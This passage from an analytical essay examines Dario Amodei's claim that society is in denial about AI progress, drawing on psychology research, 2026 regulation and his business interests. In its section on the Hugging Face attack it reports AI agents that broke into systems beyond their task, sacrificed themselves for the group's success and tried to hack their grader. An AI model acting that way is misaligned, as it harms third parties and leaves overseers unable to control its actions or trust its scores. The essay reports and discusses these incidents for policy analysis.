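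People did much better when the series fell instead of rising. When 35 students at Utrecht had to continue a falling series, the typical student took more than half of the exponent into account, and about a quarter were right. This suggests that the falling cost of a fixed level of AI ability might give people a better sense of progress than a rising score.

Hamann (2022) warns in *On getting it right by being wrong* that one seminal study in this field is "seriously flawed", although other researchers increasingly cite it. The exact value of β in these early results therefore deserves little weight, but researchers using quite different methods found the same error during the pandemic.

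*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, at a time when President Trump was playing down the virus. Errors in estimating growth can therefore depend partly on politics, or on whom people listen to.

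In the second experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often forget how growth speeds up, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses improved, and they supported social distancing more than the others. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Participants who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those of participants who guessed in one go, and they too were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. People who change their minds after reading three sentences or doing a few sums were probably not in denial. If a short explanation had the same effect on people who doubt AI progress, Amodei would have evidence of a misunderstanding, which is much easier to fix than denial.

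Knowing that exponential growth is hard to judge does little to stop people from underestimating it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extended epidemic curves during the pandemic, when people were well aware of the difficulty. Their estimates were still far too low, especially when the epidemic was well advanced and the graph had a linear scale. They did better with a logarithmic scale.

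*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of "humanity not understanding the exponential function", and extrapolates the trend to models roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. This bias could explain some surprise at AI progress. If the time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours after a year. Someone who assumes it grows by 27 hours every 3.6 months will expect about 117 hours.

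But the experiments can only show that people misjudge a curve when the right answer is known, not that AI will stay on an exponential curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February and estimated that growth had already begun to slow. Progress since then counts against that result, but the researchers understood exponentials. The pandemic illustrates the opposite error of extending an exponential too far. The US had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020, and anyone who assumed they would keep doubling every three days would have expected that by early May there would be more cases than Americans.

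Even people who try hard to be accurate have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict AI scores on two difficult tests. They underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023, in which AI experts were even further off. These people had looked at the evidence and had no obvious motive to be wrong, so a forecast that turns out too low is weak evidence of denial.

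### Warnings that people get used to

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat signs of danger as part of ordinary life. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, researchers studied how residents responded to aftershock warnings. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* explains that those who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume later shocks would spare them too. They knew about the hazard but drew the wrong conclusion from their luck.

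Communication can make this worse. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a game in which players had to decide whether to leave before a possible disaster and could send their neighbors signals of safety or danger. Signals of safety spread more than warnings, and very few players left if they had heard nothing. Some players apparently took the lack of news as good news and signaled safety to others. Those signals looked like reports of safety but came from players who knew no more than the people receiving them.

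A case from Japan shows that awareness of a danger can do little to make people act. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, officials ran a campaign to teach residents about disasters. The share who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018, according to *Can nudges save lives?* But when heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74% evacuated. Many of the others may have been safe where they were, but the gap is so large that checking shelters and routes clearly did not lead many people to evacuate.

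Something similar could be happening with AI. In his January essay, Amodei complains that sensational voices dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash. Someone who heard those warnings and then saw nothing terrible happen may have drawn the same conclusion as the residents of California. But disaster researchers usually study dangers they know were real. An observer who doesn't know how AI will turn out can't tell whether the early warnings were near misses, in which case people were wrong to relax, or false alarms, in which case they were right to trust the next warning less.

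### When everyone waits for someone else

In pluralistic ignorance, people privately believe one thing but wrongly think that everyone else believes another, because nobody speaks up. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley produced the effect in 1968 by letting smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When each student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. Students who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, an explanation similar to the "trick of the light" Amodei describes.

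The experiment shows that people can misread a danger because the others in the room look calm. It is harder to say how often this happens with opinions about society. *The accuracy of gist* challenges the view that people have little idea how attitudes around them have changed. Researchers had tested people's knowledge of these changes by asking for exact percentages, but someone can get a percentage badly wrong and still know which way opinion has moved.

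Pluralistic ignorance seems an unlikely explanation for attitudes to AI in general, because majorities of Americans openly tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. It is more plausible inside a company. Eight managers might each expect AI to take over much of their department's work, hear nobody mention it in the planning meeting, and approve the usual hiring budget. To test this, a researcher would have to ask each manager what they expect and what they think the others expect. If they all expect the change but think the others don't, that would count against Amodei's image of the wave, because the managers would see it coming and just not mention it.

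### The "AI denialism" debate

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg makes Amodei's charge more bluntly. In Big Think, he argues that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their place as the most intelligent beings. He says this is why so many people believe that AI is stalling, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. Mind Matters (2026) replied that he had not named any denialists or cited anyone for the views he attacked, and had treated disagreement as a psychological coping mechanism.

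The reply's objection is serious. If doubt is a symptom of grief, then a careful argument for doubt is only a more elaborate symptom, and nothing a doubter says can count against the diagnosis. A skeptic could just as easily attribute belief to a longing for miracles. Rosenberg may be right about some people's feelings, but those feelings do not show whether their arguments are correct.

Mounk criticizes articles that portray AI as incompetent, articles that dismiss it as a "stochastic parrot" (a program that repeats likely sequences of words without understanding), and articles that play down its economic effects. Articles of the first kind often get present facts wrong. The second kind comes closest to the trick of the light, because these articles accept what the models do but treat it as less meaningful. Mounk answers that if a chatbot does in moments what takes skilled people weeks,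 the world will change regardless of how the chatbot works.

That is a good answer to anyone who uses the phrase as a reason to stop thinking. But one commenter on the article, a programmer who works in AI, used it as part of an argument. He thought that developers kept having to patch models for particular topics because the models depend on patterns in text, and that patching would not scale to general intelligence. He may be mistaken, but his prediction is testable. Someone can predict slow productivity gains, as the economic articles do, and still think the technology remarkable, so "denialism" is a poor description of those articles.

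Bregman compares AI skeptics to climate deniers, whose position kept changing as temperatures rose. In his account, skeptics first called AI a parrot, then admitted that it could mimic but said it would never reason, then said that no serious business used it, and then called it a bubble. Someone who made each of these claims in turn, and always concluded that there was nothing to worry about, does seem to have started from that conclusion. But Bregman is describing a group, and its members may have held different views all along. Besides, a reasonable person should give up a claim after the evidence has refuted it.

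The comparison with climate also assumes a level of agreement that doesn't exist. Almost all climate scientists accept a physical theory of why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of where the trends in AI lead, and the typical expert expects human-level AI decades later than Amodei does. Bregman stretches the charge of denial further when he applies the phrase "the left's version of climate denial" to people who refuse to engage and just shout no. Someone who wants to halt AI because she thinks it could take over the economy has considered the prospect of powerful AI and believes in it.

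Landymore objected to the tsunami image. He argued that such talk encourages fatalism by suggesting that AI's progress is inevitable, and that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic has a major hand in it. Tsunamis happen regardless of what people decide, but companies build AI, and governments and customers can influence how fast they build it. Someone could therefore accept everything Amodei says about capability and still reject the metaphor.

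### Even odds and an empty beach

The people on the beach look foolish because the wave is certainly there, but Amodei is far less certain about AI. He told Patel that his short dates had only even odds of being right. In his January essay, he writes that powerful AI could be "considerably further out", that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that people who are skeptical of the risks may be right. Someone who gives his short dates a 30% chance differs from him by 20 percentage points. If she is in denial, it is hard to see why he isn't also in denial to a lesser degree.

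This defense covers only doubts about the next few years. Amodei gave the "country of geniuses" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, so anyone who thinks it almost impossible by 2036 disagrees with him sharply, though they may still have reasons.

The best reply on Amodei's behalf is that a 50% chance of so large a change should prompt much more preparation than is visible. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if powerful AI arrived. It is worth taking if the chance of arrival is above 5%. Amodei, at 50%, should take it, as should the doubter, at 30%, and the typical member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On this argument, people who disagree about the date by decades should still agree about many precautions, and doubt that powerful AI will arrive by 2028 is a poor reason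 for taking none.

How soon a government should act depends on how long its precautions take to prepare. A government that could write a good rule in a month might sensibly wait for better evidence, but one that has to train hundreds of inspectors or redesign unemployment insurance has to start before the evidence is complete. Amodei accepts part of the case for waiting. His essay recommends limited rules now, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence of danger appears, because regulations often backfire and can destroy economic value.

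The reply is convincing, but it replaces the original charge. Someone who agrees that there may well be a wave and stays on the beach hasn't mistaken it for a trick of the light. At worst she is in implicatory denial, and Cohen criticizes only people who know what they should do, have the means and would run no risk by doing it. On a real beach, everyone knows to head for higher ground. With AI, people who take the forecast equally seriously disagree about what to do. Bregman wants Europe to build more data centers, while others want to stop building them, and a 50-year-old accountant who fully believed Amodei's forecast would still have to guess which job to retrain for.

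## Whether governments have acted

Only governments can take many of the precautions that would be worthwhile even if human-level AI were unlikely, such as testing models before release or redesigning unemployment insurance. Amodei told Kamath that governments had failed to act because the public was unaware of the dangers. Even if governments have failed to act, there may be a different reason.

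### What existed in February 2026

Some governments had acted by then. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of such dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, to take effect in 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

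The European Union had gone further. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. But the European Commission could not fine them for breaking these rules until August 2026.

In Washington, policy had moved away from regulating AI. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share the results of safety tests on their largest models with the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei objected that the proposed ban would have blocked state rules without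 putting any federal ones in their place (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

International summits on AI had also shifted their focus from hazards to benefits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Paris held an AI Action Summit in 2025, and Delhi held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026 with a program built around people, planet and progress. Amodei spoke at the Delhi summit the same month Kamath interviewed him, and the shift may have influenced his answer.

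Governments had a better record than Amodei suggested, judged by what he wanted at the time. In his June essay, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic concluded that the law should at first require only transparency, so it supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act. With these, two states had passed roughly the kind of law he was asking for. His complaint was much fairer as a criticism of the federal government, which had no such law and was trying to get rid of the state laws.

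### Other reasons for doing little

Officials had heard about the dangers of AI. Amodei testified about them to a Senate committee in July 2023. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Vice President Vance also knew about AI safety as a subject, but said in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead.

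Competition with China better explains the federal government's position. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House approved of the companies' race because it did not want the US to lose its lead. Officials who think this way must expect AI to be powerful, or they would have little reason to race for it. Amodei accepts part of the argument for racing, since he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

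The industry also lobbied. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2025, technology investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Lobbying probably weakened some bills and stopped others, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed despite it.

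Some people doubted regulation for reasons unrelated to money. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, and the June essay explains why with an example from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that proved to matter very little could take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can correct such a mistake within weeks by rewriting its policy, but a legislature may take years.

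Legislatures are slow even when they want to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. The Commission could not fine the makers of those models until 64 months after its proposal. METR found that the longest time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it grows more than 500-fold in 64 months.

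Amodei's case is strongest if "awareness" means believing the forecast. As he recalled in June, most policymakers had judged AI by what it could do at the time, which was probably one cause of the inaction. But an official who fully expected a "country of geniuses" by 2028 might still have put the race with China first, or thought that no available rule would help. Events in the rest of 2026 made the dangers much harder to miss, which should have led governments to act if unawareness was the main obstacle.

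### Mythos Preview

The first of these events was the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in the spring. Amodei writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and showed that leading models could help to disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Defenders have to write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer that hasn't been updated. Making flaws easier to find can therefore help attackers first, even if it makes software safer in the long run.

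According to Amodei, many policymakers became more open to acting after this, and rival companies came to accept positions that Anthropic had held for years. The Trump administration issued an executive order that he welcomed as an incremental move towards a greater role for government in AI. He wanted much more, but the order was a change of direction for an administration that had spent the previous year fighting AI rules.

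His June essay begins with Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down, but he is so slow that greeting another tree takes him a day. Amodei compares political institutions to him, and says that AI could go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to act. This differs from the explanation for inaction he gave Kamath, in which the people on the beach misread what they see, because Treebeard could understand the danger and still act too late. Amodei also grants that slowness is often right for institutions with such grave powers.

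### Testing models like airplanes

In the essay, Amodei calls for binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The testers would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, or have it withdrawn. It could do the testing itself or authorize private organizations, which it would inspect and hold to set standards.

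Amodei would limit the government's power to the four dangers and wants protection against favoritism, because an official who could block any model for any reason might reward friendly companies. He adds that the most powerful systems may later need stricter treatment, more like nuclear material than aircraft.

The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for outside testing, but AI models are harder to test than aircraft. Engineers know a great deal about how wings and engines fail, and an airline may fly a certified design for decades. AI developers replace their best models within months and often discover abilities they had not tested for. A slow agency could delay useful models without making them safer. In the same essay, Amodei complains about such delays in medicine, where drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

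### Europe does two things at once

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. As written, these are the strongest powers over advanced models in any of the laws discussed here.

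Days earlier, the EU had postponed other parts of the same law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The two decisions are compatible, because the enforcement powers concern what a model can do, while the delayed duties concern how a business uses it. Neither shows that Europe began to take human-level AI more seriously in 2026, since the date for the enforcement powers had been in the law since 2024 and the delay came from worries about the burden on business.

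### The attack on Hugging Face

During the summer, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their performance. This is a known danger of reinforcement learning, because tampering with the score can bring as much reward as doing the task.

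Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every leading developer to act as if this incident had been its own.

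Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Coxon gave the same reasons as Amodei, namely the accelerating pace of progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

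### Three steps to slow down

In the September essay, Amodei proposes that companies make their models more capable at a slower rate. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banks already work with embedded supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone.

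2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such cooperation are legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.

3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, and to verify that they comply.

According to ABC News, Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, because satellites could count missile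 silos, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data center.

The heads of other laboratories responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon, Washington time, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, adding that the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

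David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

### "A little better than I expected"

In February, Amodei told Kamath that technical safety work was going a little better than he expected and that society's awareness was a little worse. In September, he asked for more time for the technical work. His first reason, that AI was helping to build its successors, is consistent with the February assessment, because safety research can be ahead of schedule and still fall behind if the models improve much faster than planned.

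The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Amodei's earlier description of the technical work as the part that was going well, because the attack was evidence about alignment itself. A leading company's agents had pursued a goal in ways nobody wanted, and Amodei thought other companies' agents could do the same. He no longer described the technical work as going well, but he still believed researchers could make good use of a delay. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

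Amodei's view of who had to act changed too. In February he complained about the public and governments, but in September he wanted AI companies, including his own, to slow down first. He was thus treating the pace of AI development as something the companies could control.

He also defended some earlier inaction. He argued in the essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive or launch cyberattacks to any great extent. He compared studying them to prevent such behavior to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, governments that ignored the calls for a pause then made the right decision, whatever their reasons.

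### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House. Six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

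Amodei (2026) was more positive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he credits the accord with recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and welcomes a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both would have been surprising in February. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces embarrassment rather than a fine, and is most likely to break one when a rival is about to overtake it.

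### Incidents and arguments

In 2026, politicians and AI companies began to treat loss of control as a present problem. Berkowitz reports that in September, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Much of the public had been uneasy since 2023, so officials were partly catching up with voters. The September declarations also came 51 days before the midterms, when data centers were unpopular and a crackdown on AI looked like a way to win votes.

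Incidents did more than arguments to bring this about. Amodei had been making his case in testimony, essays and interviews for three years, and for much of that time federal policy had moved away from his position. He says policymakers became more receptive after Mythos Preview, and he called for a slowdown only after the attack on Hugging Face and the summer's acceleration. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also attributes the changed politics to a summer of incidents and to warnings from employees. Coxon's warning was an argument, but it probably carried so much weight because he was an insider and could point to something that had just happened.

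Arguments still mattered. California and New York passed their laws before either Mythos Preview or the attack, largely because researchers and campaigners had persuaded legislators that transparency was valuable. Arguments also gave officials proposals to adopt when they finally wanted to act, including outside testing and embedded evaluators. Without the incidents, officials might not have adopted those proposals for years.

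Amodei claimed that governments had not acted because people were unaware. Awareness has risen sharply since September, but the federal government's main response has been a voluntary agreement. This does not refute him, because two months is too short to expect a major law. It does suggest that competition with China, slow procedures and disagreement over the remedy were separate obstacles.

### The bills in Congress

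The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require independent evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set licensing requirements for the evaluators. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

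Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

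Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, added that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, which would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

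The attack on Hugging Face shows how demanding the test would be. The attack did minimal damage, so the department would have had to prove that the same agents were about to cause a disaster. Amodei estimated that a more capable swarm might cause one in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could reasonably decide that this was not imminent.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had been promoting since June. The draft fell short of Amodei's June essay at least on evaluators, since the essay proposed that the government authorize and inspect private testers and hold them to standards. The requirement to go to court is easier to defend, because Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Hashim calls the draft weak but says it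 improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Amodei took a much stronger position on 30 November. In his second essay on pacing, he calls for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. The October draft would have overridden the main state laws on the subject.

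Amodei paired the proposals with voluntary steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and that for 14 days after training a new leading model it will not use that model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, so the waits would add at most 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

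Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many more years than America's lead over China allows. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They agree that the danger is serious and close. Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's alternative by the end of November, and it would still have to decide whether Lifland or Amodei is right about the remedy.

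## Whether Amodei's own interests weaken the claim

Amodei gains a great deal if people believe him. Anthropic sells the technology that he says is about to match human intelligence, and it needs investors to pay for each new model. Its shares opened on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, which raised the company's value from about $1.5 trillion to more than $2 trillion. At the opening price, the founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each, according to d'Ancona (2026) in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Amodei is also asking Congress for laws that would bind his competitors.

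### Clouds and barometers

Amodei's interests matter less when people can check his evidence for themselves than when they have to decide how far to trust him. He told Kamath that most of his worldview follows from what anyone can see, but his case that human-level AI will arrive soon also depends on evidence the public can't see.

| Part of the case | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
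|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Published laws for pre-training | That Anthropic's own pre-training still brings gains, and that its RL improves steadily on many kinds of task |
| Ability | Proofs, benchmark scores and released models | What unreleased models can do |
| AI speeding up AI research | METR's published findings | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Demand | Revenue, since Anthropic filed to go public in October | The revenue figures Amodei quoted in February |
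| Public awareness | Polls, markets and laws | Nothing |

Amodei's interests don't affect whether a scaling law holds. When Google DeepMind corrected the 2020 paper, it had a strong incentive to expose any mistake its rivals had made.

Amodei's interests affect how much weight his word should carry as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is close. If Amodei would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing him should raise her estimate to 79%. If his interests would lead him to say it 60% of the time even when it was false, her estimate should rise only to 39%. If he would say it whether or not it was true, her estimate should stay at 30%. A conflict of interest can therefore make his word useless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to think the opposite is true.

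Amodei wrote down his scaling hypothesis in 2017, four years before he had a company to promote, so the company can't explain why he came to believe it. But it could explain why he still believes it, since someone who has built a $2 trillion business on a forecast would find that forecast painful to give up. He could be sincere and still read ambiguous results too favorably.

### "Is this something you have to do?"

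Kamath suspected that Amodei's modesty was a strategy. In The Singju Post's transcript, he asked whether "this projection of humility" was normal for companies with shareholders. Amodei replied that warning people about your own product is "not an effective marketing strategy", and that Kamath should look at what companies do and ignore what they say.

Warnings have probably done Anthropic some harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company tells investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic had already experienced some of what it described. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or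 fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

A stand that hurts a company can also bring it good publicity. D'Ancona writes that the quarrel sent Claude to the top of the app rankings as people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital", and called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. The shared date is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies update their products all the time.

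A larger problem with Amodei's reply is that it addresses only the danger he described in his tsunami remark, not his claim that AI is close to human level. Few customers will pay extra for a model because it might be dangerous, but many will pay for one that is nearly as intelligent as a person. Amodei therefore has a commercial interest in buyers believing that claim, and he did not tell Kamath why they should discount that interest.

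The prospectus offers a partial test, because its readers are deciding whether to buy shares and the company can be sued over false statements in it. If danger helped to sell the company, Anthropic would have stressed it there. Nolan was struck by how much the prospectus disclosed, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that the whole insurance industry could not cover a disaster. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Both descriptions can be accurate, since any mention of human extinction is startling in a prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, Anthropic treats danger as something that might put investors off, which supports Amodei.

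### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Amodei's main example of Anthropic acting against its commercial interests was withholding the first version of Claude. He said the company had it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and did not release it for fear of starting an arms race. By his account, the delay gave the world a few more months and probably lost Anthropic its chance to lead in consumer AI.

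He called this "well documented", but the documentation comes mostly from Anthropic. The company gave a similar account in March 2023, saying it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research first. The account is more credible because it came long before Amodei needed the story for an interview. It does not show how much Anthropic gave up by waiting, since nobody knows whether a small, little-known company could have matched ChatGPT's success.

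Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of what it could do to other people's software. Such restraint is unusual for the company. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, and he told Patel that the pressure to survive economically while keeping its values was "just incredible", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

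### Regulatory capture

Kamath then suggested that regulation would make it harder for newcomers to compete with Anthropic. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei disagreed completely. He said California's SB 53 exempts every company with less than $500 million in annual revenue and so applies only to Anthropic and three or four others.

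He was nearly right about the law. Its main duties, including publishing a plan for catastrophic risks, apply only to developers above that revenue who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A smaller company that trains such a model still has to report serious safety incidents and publish some basic information. Very few start-ups can afford a training run of that size, so the law does little to keep them out.

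David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made the accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge a month later. After Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers were using Claude, LeCun told an alarmed senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and aimed to regulate open models, which anyone can download, out of existence.

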